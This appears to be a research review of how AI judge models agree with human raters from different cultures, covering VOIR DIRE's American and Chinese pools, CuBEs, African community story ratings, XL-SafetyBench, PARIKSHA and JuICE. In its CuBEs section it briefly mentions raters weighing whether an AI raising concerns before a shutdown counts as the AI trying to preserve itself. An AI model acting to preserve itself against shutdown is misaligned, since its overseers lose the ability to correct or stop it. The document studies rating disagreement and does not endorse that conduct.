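The calculation's accuracy depends on its assumptions. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges that rate AI's usefulness in different occupations, estimated a reliability of 0.093 for the human averages, which implies a ceiling of about 0.30. According to the paper, this is not a universal limit, because the estimate mixes disagreement between raters with differences between the tasks they rated.

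The model also treats every personal deviation as noise, although some deviations are sincere opinions. *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, describes separating sincere disagreement from rater error as an unsolved problem. One approach is to check whether a rater deviates in the same way twice. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people judged emotional scenarios, and each rater's deviations from the consensus on one half of the scenarios were compared with those on the other half. The correlation was 0.66, far too high for carelessness alone to explain.

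Whatever the members of a reference pool have in common counts as the shared view, including norms that another pool would reject. The ceiling indicates how well a judge could match that pool, not whether the pool is the right standard. Two pools can each be highly reliable and still disagree with each other.

### Two reliable pools that disagree

Lee and colleagues assembled two such pools for VOIR DIRE, published in June 2026 and named after the questioning of prospective jurors for bias. It contains 626 images, each with a question to be answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the images show American food, clothing or buildings, and the other half show matching subjects from mainland China. For example, an American festive meal is matched with a Chinese one.

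One of their examples is a convenience store meal. Such food has a reputation for low quality in the United States, while people in mainland China see convenience stores as a source of fresh, reliable meals. Two people can recognize the meal equally well and still rate it very differently.

Five American and five mainland Chinese raters scored every image. Raters within each pool agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a reliability measure for any number of raters) of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, but the correlation between the two pools' average ratings was −0.12. If alpha is treated as single-rater reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula gives reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.93 for the two averages. The averages could still correlate at about 0.95 with that much noise, so noise can't explain the disagreement between the pools.

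The raters understood what they saw. Both pools gave nearly the same answers when asked to place each image on a scale from Chinese to American, and they agreed that the questions were mostly subjective.

The overall correlation between the American and Chinese pools is negative because each pool preferred images from its own culture. On average, the Americans rated American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, and the Chinese raters rated Chinese images 0.85 points higher than American ones. Within the subsets of images that Lee and colleagues examined, the correlation was positive, from 0.04 to 0.39, so the negative overall figure does not mean that Americans and Chinese people have opposite tastes.

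The images also overstate how much the two populations disagree in general, because the researchers looked for questions that would divide them. They rejected a picture of instant noodles with the question "How good does this look?" because both pools gave it similar ratings. In the final set, both pools rated 227 images at 4 or above and 39 at 2 or below, leaving 360 contested images.

### Which pool the judges matched

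Six models that can interpret images served as judges. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout come from American companies, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash from Chinese ones. Each judge rated every image under ten versions of the prompt that varied in language and persona.

Lee and colleagues measured cultural tilt in two ways. The error-based tilt is the judge's mean absolute error (MAE) against the American raters minus its MAE against the Chinese raters:

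Δ = MAE against Americans − MAE against Chinese = 1.367 − 1.029 = 0.338

A positive value means the judge's scores are closer to those of the Chinese raters. Here, they were closer by about a third of a point on the five-point scale.

The normalized tilt, T, shows where a judge's rating falls relative to the two pools' averages. It is −1 at the Chinese average, +1 at the American average and 0 halfway between them. Suppose the American raters give an image an average of 2, the Chinese raters give it an average of 4 and the judge gives it 3.5. The judge is halfway from the midpoint to the Chinese average, so T is −0.5. Its errors are 1.5 against the Americans and 0.5 against the Chinese raters, so Δ is 1.0. Unlike Δ, T does not grow just because the pools are far apart.

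The overall Δ hides a large difference between the two sets of images:

| | MAE against American raters | MAE against Chinese raters | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| American images | 0.87 | 1.10 | −0.23 |
| Chinese images | 1.83 | 0.94 | +0.89 |
| All images | 1.367 | 1.029 | +0.338 |

The judges' ratings were closer to the Americans' on American images and much closer to the Chinese raters' on Chinese images. Much of the second result came from food, since Δ was 1.29 on Chinese dishes and only 0.21 on Chinese buildings.

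A judge with no cultural preference could produce this pattern, so the pattern does not show that the judges have Chinese values. For example, Americans might give an American image 4.5 and a Chinese image 2, while Chinese raters give them 3.5 and 4.5. A judge that gives every image a 4 has an average error of 1.25 against the Americans and 0.5 against the Chinese raters, so its Δ is 0.75. The same judge would appear to lean toward the Americans if the images were ones that Americans liked and Chinese raters disliked.

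The actual judges behaved somewhat like this one, rating American images only 0.16 points higher than Chinese ones. Both pools showed a far larger difference. Lee and colleagues therefore say that the direction of the lean on these images reflects which pool was more permissive on the contested ones.

Their check with real photographs supports this caution. Gemini 3 Pro Image generated all the images in the main study, so the researchers repeated the ratings with 30 pairs of photographs of the same subjects. The pools disagreed about as much as they had over the generated versions. The judges again leaned toward the Chinese raters on Chinese images (+0.18) and toward the Americans on American ones (−0.39). These average about −0.1, a slight lean toward the Americans. Sixty photographs are too few to establish that the overall lean has reversed, but the tendency to lean toward raters from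 the image's own culture held up better than the overall lean toward the Chinese raters.

### Missing low scores and the lean that remains

Lee and colleagues attribute the tilt to two separate failures. The first, which they call a calibration failure, is that the judges rarely used the bottom of the scale. Ratings of 1 or 2 made up only 6% to 16% of each judge's scores. On the 213 images that Americans rated 2 or lower on average, the judges gave ratings that low only 10% to 24% of the time. When Americans dislike an image that Chinese raters like, a judge that rarely goes below 3 will usually be closer to the Chinese raters.

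Models were also reluctant to give harsh ratings in *StereoTales* (2026), where people and models rated how harmful stereotypes were. Models used the top of the scale, where the harshest ratings are, less than people did. But this varied by developer. Google's models gave lower harm ratings than people did, by as much as a point on some attributes, while several OpenAI models matched or slightly exceeded the human ratings.

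The other failure, which Lee and colleagues call an orientation failure, is the lean that remains when the judges use low scores more often. Telling the judges to answer as an American raised the share of low ratings on the 213 images to between 22% and 27% at most and moved T on Chinese images closer to zero, but T stayed negative for five of the six judges. The researchers conclude that missing low scores cannot fully explain the lean.

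The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the calibration failure. Even under the American persona, the judges gave low ratings to only about a quarter of the images that the Americans rated low. Most of the calibration failure was therefore still present when the researchers measured the remaining lean, and could account for some or all of that lean.

All six judges correlated better with the Chinese raters than with the American ones, which offers some independent support. But a floor on the scores, unlike a uniform shift or compression, does change correlations, because it erases the differences between a 1, a 2 and a 3, and the Americans gave many low ratings. A better test would compare the judges with both pools on images that the two pools rated equally high on average.

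Lee and colleagues rule out two other explanations. The first is random error, which would not follow the pattern of human disagreement. The judges' lean on each image correlated strongly (−0.72) with the gap between the American and Chinese ratings. The second is that the judges were applying an internationally familiar view of Chinese culture. In that case, their lean should have been weaker on images that raters thought foreigners would not understand, but it was slightly stronger.

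### Developer origin, personas and worked examples

American-made judges, too, agreed more with the Chinese raters than with the American raters. On Chinese images, their average error was 1.74 against the American raters and 1.00 against the Chinese raters. Chinese-made judges had errors of 1.92 and 0.88, respectively. If a judge simply reflected the tastes of its developer's country, the American-made judges should have been closer to the American raters.

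Across all images, Δ was 0.096 points lower for judges from American developers. The difference is statistically significant by MAE but not by correlation (p = 0.52). The calculation accounts for the choice of images but not for the choice of models, and three models per country are too few to say much about American or Chinese developers in general. The Chinese-made GLM-5 was the judge closest to the American raters on American images.

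Persona prompts had a larger effect, around half a point. When the persona matched the culture in the image, a judge's error against raters from that culture averaged 0.81, compared with 1.09 when it did not match. A longer persona that described the person's age and social media use worked no better than a short one. Five of the six judges moved further toward the Chinese raters when given a Chinese persona than toward the American raters when given an American one. Only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint on Chinese images, reaching a T of +0.13 under an American persona.

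To see how closely any judge could match each pool, the researchers picked the best of the ten prompts for every judge. The smallest errors were:

| | Best MAE against American raters | Best MAE against Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American images | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Chinese images | 1.26 | 0.68 |

American opinions of Chinese images were the hardest to reproduce. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, using an American persona and a prompt written in Chinese. Its error was 1.26 points, while the American and Chinese raters differed by 2.16 points on those images, so the judge predicted the Americans' ratings better than the Chinese raters' own ratings would have. These figures slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, because the researchers chose and tested the prompts on the same images.

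The researchers also gave each judge five example images that human raters had already scored, one for each score from 1 to 5. They varied whether the scores came from American or Chinese raters and whether the images were American or Chinese. The share of low ratings on Chinese images stayed at 11% to 13%, even though the examples included a 1 and a 2. The share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points.

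The examples also made the tilt worse. T on Chinese images moved from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44, even when the examples came from American raters. Switching between American and Chinese raters' examples changed T by at most 0.04. The examples canceled much of the benefit of an American persona, moving T from −0.20 to between −0.30 and −0.37, and Llama 4 Scout no longer crossed the midpoint. However, five ratings without explanations are a weak way to teach a norm, so longer or better-explained examples might still work.

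### Raters and questions

The researchers recruited the ten raters, all aged 24 to 30, through university social media groups. All ten were familiar with both cultures, and Lee and colleagues argue that this probably reduced the disagreement between the pools, since people who know only one culture might differ more. This familiarity also makes the raters unusual in both countries. High reliability within a pool shows that its five young graduates share a standard, but older people in the same country might reject that standard.

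The questions are a more serious limitation for value alignment. Whether a meal looks appealing is mostly a matter of taste, and a wrong answer does little harm. Judges may well behave differently when a question involves duty and authority, such as whether a woman should marry against her parents' wishes. A judge that avoids low ratings for food might readily give one to advice it considers harmful. VOIR DIRE's finding that two reliable pools can lead to opposite conclusions about the same judge applies to any subject on which the pools disagree, but the size and direction of the tilt apply only to these images.

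### Reporting each pool separately

Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers report a judge's agreement with every available reference pool and treat differences in agreement between pools as a property of the judge. Otherwise, a judge that correlates at 0.50 with American raters and 0.10 with Chinese raters may pass as a good judge of "human preference".

Combining the pools does not solve the problem. Suppose the two pools' averages are equally spread out and correlate at −0.12, as in VOIR DIRE. A judge that reproduced the American average exactly would correlate with the combined average at

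√((1 − 0.12) / 2) = 0.66

A judge that reproduced the Chinese average exactly would also score 0.66. A researcher who reported only the combined figure would describe the two judges as equally good and would not see that they disagree about almost everything.

Using agreement between humans as the benchmark for judges can mislead in the same way. The best judge's weighted kappa was 0.27 with the pool it matched better, while the kappa between the two human pools was below zero. The judge seems to agree with people better than they agree with each other only because its ratings are closer to one pool's.

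The main objection is that separate figures for each country can make differences between a few individuals look like differences between nations. CREHate and VOIR DIRE used only five raters per country for each item. In the offensiveness ratings that Davani and colleagues collected, individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance. Averaging five raters reduces that to 7.9%, which is still more than twice the 3.6% for country and region combined. If other ratings vary similarly, the gap between two five-person pools depends more on who took part than on where they live. A pool would need about eleven raters for the two influences to be equal. Having the same raters grade more responses would not help, because a harsh rater would grade the additional responses harshly too.

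When there are only a few raters, one of them can change which model ranks first. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models had chosen to match sentences. Removing one of the three raters moved Claude 3 Haiku from third place to first, and removing a different one moved it to last.

Larger pools do not fully remove the problem. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) randomly split the 4,309 raters in the D3CODE data into two equal groups and looked in each for links between the raters' backgrounds, the wording of the comments and the ratings. Only about half of the links appeared in both groups. Egyptian raters, for example, responded distinctively to abusive words in one group but not in the other. A country's figure may therefore reflect the particular raters sampled rather than the country as a whole.

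This objection applies less to VOIR DIRE than to most studies, because its raters agreed closely within each pool and hardly at all between pools. A researcher could test this division by regrouping the ten raters at random, as CREHate did with its own raters. There are 126 ways to split ten people into two groups of five, and the split by nationality would probably produce one of the largest gaps. That result would show that these two groups differ, but testing whether other Americans and Chinese people differ in the same way would require new raters.

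The objection is therefore stronger against treating a pool of raters as representative of a country than against reporting pools separately. Researchers can publish each rater's scores and calculate the uncertainty by resampling raters as well as responses. If the difference between two pools disappears when one rater is left out, it should not count as evidence of a cultural tilt.

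## Agreement between judges and raters, country by country

Lee and colleagues compared judges with raters from two countries. Other researchers have covered more places, usually with only a handful of raters in each, and their results differ widely. Within one study, correlations between judges and raters range from 0.26 for a South African community to 0.89 for a Kenyan one. The judges' norms could explain a gap that large, but so could disagreement among the raters, the task, or how much of the local norm the prompt supplies.

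### Twelve countries and 1,860 labels

To choose a judge model for CuBEs, an automated safety test published in October 2026, Ayad and colleagues compared four candidates with human raters in 12 countries. They wrote 11 questions on which reasonable people might differ, such as whether helping with a practical task counts as validating the belief behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned these into 31 short scenes for each country. In one, a user suspects *usog*, an illness that, in Filipino folk belief, a child can get from a stranger's greeting. The AI names medical causes first but agrees to help the user record the visit alongside the symptoms. Raters then answered "yes", "partially" or "no" when asked whether the AI was reinforcing a delusion.

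The 60 raters produced 1,860 labels, and the four judges labeled the same scenes. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed most with the local majorities, with a weighted kappa of 0.633. Gemini 3 Flash agreed nearly as much, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 agreed less.

A kappa of 0.63 looks modest until it is set beside the raters' agreement with each other, which was only 0.28 overall. Treating 0.28 as the reliability of a single rater, the expected correlation between one rater and the average of four others is

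√(0.28 × 0.61) = 0.41

where 0.61 is the reliability of the four-person average. The best judges therefore seem to have predicted the local majority better than a typical local rater would have. This is a rough comparison, because it sets a kappa beside a correlation and a majority vote beside an average. A direct check would score each rater against the other four in the same way as the judges.

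Agreement among the raters also varied a great deal by country:

| Weighted kappa between raters | Countries |
|---|---|
| 0.52 to 0.54 | Nigeria, Egypt |
| 0.30 to 0.39 | Uganda, Pakistan, United States, Australia, Philippines |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Germany, Canada, United Kingdom, India, France |

The judges agreed most with the majority in countries where raters agreed most with each other, such as Nigeria (kappa 0.543). The agreement ceiling predicts this pattern, since even a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.60 with the average of the five French raters (kappa 0.103), compared with 0.93 in Nigeria. Ayad and colleagues accept that some apparent judge error may reflect differing interpretations within a country. They do not report the judges' agreement for each country, so readers cannot tell where the judges fell furthest below the ceiling.

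Four of the five countries at the bottom of the table are Western. Judge agreement could be lower in France than in Nigeria because the French raters disagreed more with one another. A researcher who overlooked this might conclude that the judge was more accurate for Nigerians than for the French.

### Whether judges flatten cultural differences

Ayad and colleagues also conclude that judges default to one "modal" perspective and understate the differences between countries. If so, the judges' labels should vary less from country to country than the raters' labels do. This is plausible, but the paper reports no figure for it, and the study's design makes it hard to test.

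Majority labels from five people vary by chance, so a judge's labels could vary less even if the judge made no mistakes. Chance also weakens the finding that only one of the 11 questions drew the same majority label in all 12 countries. If people in every country held the same view on every question, and each country's majority label matched that view 80% of the time, all 12 labels would match on about 7% of questions (0.8¹²), which is less than one in 11.

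Raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria said "yes, this is stereotyping", while majorities in the other nine countries said "partially" or "no". This more specific pattern is harder to dismiss as noise, but each country rated only its own scenes, 372 in all, and the Nigerian scenes may have contained cruder stereotypes. Having every country rate a common subset of scenes would show whether the difference comes from the raters or the scenes.

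Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote a short reason for each possible label, so raters and judges were choosing among one model's arguments. A persuasive argument for "no" in one country's scene could move both toward that label, raising agreement without any shared cultural understanding. Writing the reasons does not seem to have given Sonnet 4.5 an advantage as a judge, since it agreed with raters less than Gemini 3 Flash did.

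The largest numbers in the paper come from a different experiment, in which 13 models held conversations with a simulated user. The scenario specified either no country or one of the 12 countries, and Gemini 3 Flash scored each transcript from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.78 for political bias when no country was specified and 2.72 when one was. Ayad and colleagues present such gaps as evidence that tests without cultural context poorly represent how models behave around the world.

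The gaps may support that conclusion, but they do not measure judge error. Specifying a country changed the subject of the conversation from American conservatives and progressives to topics such as religion and colonial history, so the tested model may have behaved differently. The same judge scored both sets of transcripts, and there are no human grades to compare its scores with. With only nine transcripts for each score where no country was specified, the 95% interval for the gap includes zero in 64 of the 78 comparisons.

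### Five African communities

Ochieng and colleagues (August 2026) report results for each community separately. Their raters practiced on 20 stories over a week, discussed their disagreements, and then individually scored about 40 stories set in their own community. The judges were GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5 (9 billion and 122 billion parameters). All five judges used the raters' rubric and a list of the kinds of cultural marker to look for, such as food, forms of address and clothing.

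The table shows the range across the five judges. Agreement between raters is the intraclass correlation for a single rater, which is also lower when one rater scores everything higher than another. The judges' averages are the raters' averages plus the differences that Ochieng and colleagues report.

| Community | Raters | Agreement between raters | Correlation, judges and raters | Raters' average score | Judges' average scores |
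|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 | 65.6 | 60 to 72 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 | 57.4 | 58 to 64 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 76.2 | 60 to 74 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 | 24.5 | 60 to 70 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 | 62.8 | 62 to 78 |

Disagreement among raters can't explain the AmaXhosa result. The AmaXhosa raters agreed with each other as closely as the Luo raters did. Their average is somewhat noisier because there were only two raters, but a perfect judge could still have reached a correlation of about 0.88, more than twice what any of the five judges achieved. The pattern from CuBEs, in which judges did best where raters agreed, doesn't hold here.

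The small number of stories does not explain the gap either. GPT-5.5's correlation was 0.28 for AmaXhosa and 0.88 for Luo. With 40 stories per community, the 95% intervals are about −0.03 to 0.54 and 0.78 to 0.94, which do not overlap. The gap could still exist because the two AmaXhosa raters, both women in their late twenties, shared a view that others in the community would not. The Luo score came from six people aged 18 to 44.

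The judges matched Luo opinion far more closely than Kikuyu opinion, even though both communities are Kenyan and all their stories were in English. A single figure for Kenya would have hidden this difference.

### Nearly the same average for every community

The last two columns of the table are a better test of flattening than CuBEs. The raters' averages span 52 points, from 24.5 for Xichangana to 76.2 for Kikuyu. GPT-5.5's averages for the five communities fall between 60 and 63, and Kimi K2.6's fall between 58 and 63. The Gemma judge's averages span about 5 points, and the two Qwen judges' averages span 11 to 13.

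Within a community, these judges often scored better stories above worse ones, but their average scores were about the same for every community. Four of the five rated the Xichangana stories higher on average than the Hausa stories, and GPT-5.5 scored the two about equally. The communities' own raters scored the Hausa stories 33 points higher.

The judges might have been right if the stories were equally good and the Xichangana raters were just harsh. This is possible, since the same procedure produced all the stories. Raters also marked passages as connected or not connected to their culture. Xichangana raters marked 28% of the passages they selected as not connected, compared with 4% for Kikuyu raters. Each Xichangana rater also marked about 270 passages as connected, while the averages in the other communities were between 390 and 560 per rater. The low scores are consistent with these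 marks. This isn't conclusive, because the same people supplied both, and a harsh group might be harsh in both.

GPT-5.5's average for the AmaXhosa stories matched the raters' to within a point, but its scores for individual stories barely followed theirs. The reverse happened with Xichangana, where the average was far off but the ranking was somewhat better. A researcher who checked only averages would wrongly trust GPT-5.5 with AmaXhosa stories.

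Ochieng and colleagues also compared the passages that judges and raters picked out as culturally connected. They measured the overlap with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the judges miss raters' passages or add others. They counted two passages as a match when at least half the words overlapped and the category was the same. F1 averaged 0.22. It was highest for Xichangana, at 0.28, although judges' and raters' scores were furthest apart there, and only 0.23 for Luo, where their scores agreed best. A judge can evidently reach the same score as the community's raters using different evidence, so its written reasons are a poor guide to whether the score is sound.

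### Higher agreement on narrower questions

Two other studies report noticeably better agreement, and both asked their judges something more specific.

*XL-SafetyBench* tests whether a model notices a local taboo hidden in an ordinary request. In South Korea, for example, writing someone's name in red ink is taboo, so a request for help with an event might mention red name tags in passing. The judge decides from the response whether the model noticed the problem. One native speaker in each of seven countries (Germany, India, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United States) labeled 50 responses. GPT-5.2, the main judge, agreed with their labels on 87.6% of the 350 responses, with a kappa of 0.75.

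The researchers repeated the check with other judges on the 250 responses from five of the countries. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.77 with the human labels, GPT-5.2 had 0.72 and Qwen3.5-397B had 0.71. The judges agreed with each other about as much, with kappas of 0.70 to 0.78, so there is little sign that all three share a large error.

These figures may slightly overstate agreement. The raters came from the group of native speakers who had helped select the benchmark's scenarios, half of them co-authors of the paper, so many would have known the hidden taboo. The pooled kappa also doesn't show any differences between countries. Separate figures would not have helped much, because with 50 responses per country and agreement near 88%, each would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

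*XL-SafetyBench* also flipped judge labels at random in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on the observed disagreement, and the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. This suggests that random mistakes have little effect on the ranking. The simulations do not test the effect of a judge that misses taboos mainly in certain countries, and the paper acknowledges that systematic bias remains possible.

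Arif and colleagues gave their judges the documented norm. They validated Gemma 4 31B, described earlier, and Qwen 3.6 27B, which matched the human labels 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.73). All three human raters labeled 20 of the 65 responses, and each judge matched the majority label on 18 of those 20.

The check establishes that the judges and these three raters interpret a written norm in much the same way. It provides no evidence on whether people in Indonesia or Thailand would accept the advice. Three people cannot represent the 75 countries in this benchmark, and 65 responses are fewer than one per country.

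The two judges also agreed with each other more than with the raters. They matched on 94.4% of all responses in the main experiment, with a kappa of 0.88. They therefore probably share some of their differences from the raters, unlike in *XL-SafetyBench*, and a second judge of the same kind would not have exposed those shared differences.

### Indian languages and Igbo

The best-known earlier comparison is from India. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages with evaluations by GPT-4-32K. The raters worked for Karya, a data company that recruits in rural and marginalized communities. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language, half of them cultural, such as why, in Telugu tradition, a woman's parents pay for the birth of her first child.

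Three raters and the judge graded every item in two ways, by choosing the better of two responses and by scoring responses one at a time. The judge and raters agreed fairly well on the comparisons but less on the individual scores, especially in Bengali and Odia. The judge also tended to give higher scores than the raters and chose ties less often. It ranked GPT-4 near the top, while the raters ranked it closer to the middle.

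The African results suggest why choosing between two responses is easier for a judge model than scoring each one. A uniform error, such as the overly high scores on the Xichangana stories, cancels out when two responses are compared, as it does in training. A preference for one kind of advice still affects the comparison, so good agreement with raters on pairs is weaker evidence that a judge is reliable on value questions than on general quality.

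*PARIKSHA* mixed cultural questions with ones about health and finance, so its overall agreement is weak evidence of agreement on culture specifically. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions about Igbo life in southern Nigeria, such as how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. Native speakers gave each of 1,415 open-ended answers two scores from 0 to 2, one for language quality and one for faithfulness to Igbo knowledge.

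Judge models agreed with the native speakers about language quality but did not reproduce their scores for cultural fidelity. The same people rated the same answers on both criteria, so differences between groups of raters cannot explain why agreement was lower on cultural fidelity. But language quality may be easier to agree on, whatever the culture.

### Whether written norms explain the pattern

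One explanation for these results is that judges do well when the prompt states the local norm and badly when they have to supply it themselves. Arranged by how much help the judge received, the four recent studies with published figures look like this:

| Study | What the judge has to go on | What it decides | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arif and colleagues | The documented norm | Whether advice fits the norm | Kappa 0.72 to 0.73 |
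| *XL-SafetyBench* | A plain version of the offending plan, but no norm | Whether a response noticed a taboo | Kappa 0.71 to 0.77 |
| Ayad and colleagues | A prepared reason for each label | Whether an AI showed a fault | Weighted kappa up to 0.63 |
| Ochieng and colleagues | A general rubric and a list of marker types | How well a story fits a community, from 0 to 100 | Correlation 0.26 to 0.89 |

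The table's broad order fits the explanation, as does the Igbo study, where judges matched people on a general standard but not on a local one. The table is weak evidence, though. Kappa, weighted kappa and correlation are on different scales, so 0.63 in one row is not necessarily worse than 0.72 in another. The top two studies also reduced the judgment to yes or no, while the judges in the bottom row chose from 101 possible scores. The raters ranged from people who had helped build the test to paid members of the public.

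Several results do not fit this pattern, including one from *XL-SafetyBench*. Its judge has to name the taboo itself, yet it agreed with people about as well as the judges that received a documented norm. The judge's prompt did give it a substantial clue by including both the long request and the short question it was based on, in which the user openly plans to do the offending thing. Ten models recognized the taboo 83.2% of the time on average when given the short questions, compared with 49.9% when it was buried in a longer request. The judge therefore had an easier task than naming the taboo from the long request alone.

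The Luo and Hausa results are harder to reconcile with the explanation. The judges had no written norm for either community, yet for Luo their correlation with the raters was close to the highest that the raters' agreement with one another allowed. The prompt also gave the same amount of help for all five communities, so that help cannot explain the gap between 0.88 and 0.28.

More of the evidence fits a modified explanation, in which a judge needs the relevant norm but can get it from either the prompt or training. Training covers some communities much better than others, so stating the norm in the prompt should help most for the communities that training covers least. The experiments by Arif and colleagues support this for models that give advice. When the prompt gave only the country's name, 58% to 75% of the advice fit the documented norm. When it also stated the norm, 93% to 96% did,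 and the advantage of the five English-speaking countries shrank from 7–9 points to 1–3.

But those models were giving advice, and none of these studies tested the same thing in judges. To do so, researchers could have judges grade the same responses with and without the local norm in the prompt, then compare both sets of grades with those from one group of local raters. If the modified explanation is right, adding the norm should improve agreement far more for AmaXhosa than for Luo.

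Lack of knowledge may not be the whole problem. In CuBEs, much of the disagreement was about where to draw a line, such as whether raising concerns before a shutdown counts as an AI trying to preserve itself. People in the same country might know all the same relevant facts and still draw that line in different places, and no documented norm would settle the question for them or for the judge.

### Too lenient in some places, too strict in others

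Judge models have a reputation for scoring high, and several results support it. GPT-4-32K gave higher scores than the raters in *PARIKSHA*, the judges in VOIR DIRE rarely gave a 1 or a 2, and all five judges in the African study scored the Xichangana stories at least 36 points too high.

By contrast, both judges scored the Kikuyu stories lower than the community's raters did, Kimi K2.6 by 16 points and GPT-5.5 by 15. They also scored the Luo stories slightly lower than the raters did, by 6 and 4 points.

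A judge can make both errors by giving nearly every community an average score in the low 60s. Its scores will be far too high where local raters are dissatisfied and too low where they are pleased, so how researchers regard it will depend on where they test it. Subtracting a fixed amount from all the scores would not help, because the amount that corrects the Xichangana average would make the Kikuyu average about 50 points too low.

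Agreement also depends on the judge. For the AmaXhosa stories, GPT-5.5's average score matched the raters', while the larger Qwen model's was 15 points too high. The two Qwen judges gave some of the highest scores for every community, which made them the most accurate for Kikuyu, where they were only 2 or 3 points too low, and among the least accurate for Xichangana.

The judges in the study by Arif and colleagues were probably strict for a different reason. Human raters labeled 59% of the responses as aligned with the documented norm, and the judges labeled about 49%. When a judge called a response aligned, a rater agreed 96% of the time, and no rater considered any of those responses misaligned. The Gemma judge disagreed with the raters 15 times and was stricter in 13 of those cases. It may have required responses to match the exact wording of the norm, while the raters accepted advice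 that respected the custom without stating it.

Arif and colleagues can fairly call their alignment rates conservative, because their judges rarely approved something that people would not. Saying the same of scores for Xichangana would be badly wrong. Researchers can only tell whether a judge is too lenient or too strict by comparing its scores with those of local raters on the same kind of task.

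### Newer and larger judges

The most recent judges in these comparisons are GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. The CuBEs judges and GPT-5.2 are older, and GPT-4-32K, used in *PARIKSHA*, is several generations behind. All the major developers have since released newer models, so the exact figures come from judges that many researchers have already replaced.

A more capable model may not always agree better with local raters. The African study used two Qwen judges, one about 13 times the size of the other. The larger one correlated better with raters for Hausa (0.80 against 0.76), Kikuyu (0.64 against 0.57) and Xichangana (0.49 against 0.39). They tied for Luo, and the smaller one did better for AmaXhosa (0.40 against 0.29). GPT-5.5, a much stronger model overall, had a lower correlation than the smaller Qwen judge in three of the five communities.

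Each community scored only about 40 stories, so none of these differences is large enough to establish which judge is best. Estimating a correlation of 0.3 to within 0.1 would take about 320 stories per community. With about 40, a researcher could detect a newer judge that worked as well for AmaXhosa as the current ones do for Luo, but would probably miss a modest improvement.

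## Cultural errors that judges overlook and valid answers they reject

Agreement figures measure how often a judge disagrees with local raters, but they show little about what it gets wrong. A judge that misses a wrong holiday date and a judge that misses an insulting gift in a story may have the same kappa. To tell such judges apart, researchers have to collect the individual errors.

### Thin and thick errors

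*JuICE*, published in May 2026, tests whether judge models can find cultural errors in long responses. Some of these errors are thin, meaning anyone could check them against a reference work. For example, one response mentions an environmental science degree at Indonesia's Universitas Gadjah Mada, which has no such bachelor's program.

A fact check can miss thick errors. A story set in Bangladesh puts its character in a coffee shop. Coffee shops exist there, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall, so the setting feels wrong. A story set in Indonesia describes the scent of jasmine as "typically a harbinger of peace". Indonesian readers, particularly Javanese ones, associate a sudden smell of jasmine with funerals and spirits, so the sentence sounds ominous.

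The anthropologist Clifford Geertz used "thick description" for accounts that explain what an act means to the people involved. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) applied the idea to AI-generated images, and *JuICE* adapts it to text. In *JuICE*, thick cultural errors include wrong connotations, awkward tone, real elements that do not belong together, one group's custom presented as everyone's, and missing context that local readers consider essential. A wrong word counts as a thin error. The boundary is not sharp, because *JuICE* classifies a list of Indonesian religions that omits Catholicism and Confucianism as missing context, a thick error, though anyone could check the official list.

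Responses that express a documented norm can still contain many thick errors. The researchers had a judge decide whether each of 210 responses expressed the documented norm it came with. The 98 that passed contained 6.1 errors on average, compared with 8.6 for those that failed. One that passed said that Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in truffles or ice cream. This fit a norm about sweet garlic bread, but the Korean annotators knew of no such dessert. The high agreement that Arif and colleagues found therefore applies to only one norm per response, and the rest of the response goes unchecked.

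Fact-checking also overlooks cultural errors. Web searches supported claims in 2,122 sentences where annotators had marked an error. For example, one response correctly defined *han*, a Korean concept of collective grief, but then tied it much too narrowly to mourning at funerals.

### How *JuICE* collected and scored errors

The benchmark covers the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Three models wrote stories, creative ideas and practical advice in English for all four countries, and in the local language (Korean, Indonesian or Bengali) for all but the United States. This produced 150 responses for each of the seven combinations of country and language, or 1,050 in total.

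For each response, two native speakers marked every passage that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong and explained why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 separately did the same. In a second round, each native speaker checked the errors the other had found, and both checked the errors the models had found. An error stayed in the data only if everyone who checked it agreed. The 44 native speakers who took part confirmed 7,470 errors, about seven per response.

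The researchers then asked ten judge models to find the errors. They counted a judge's marking as correct if the words it shared with an annotated passage made up more than 20% of all the words in either one. The annotated jasmine passage has nine words. A judge gets credit for marking "the scent of jasmine", which covers four of them (44%), but not for marking only "jasmine", which covers one (11%).

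Precision is the share of a judge's markings that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated errors that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
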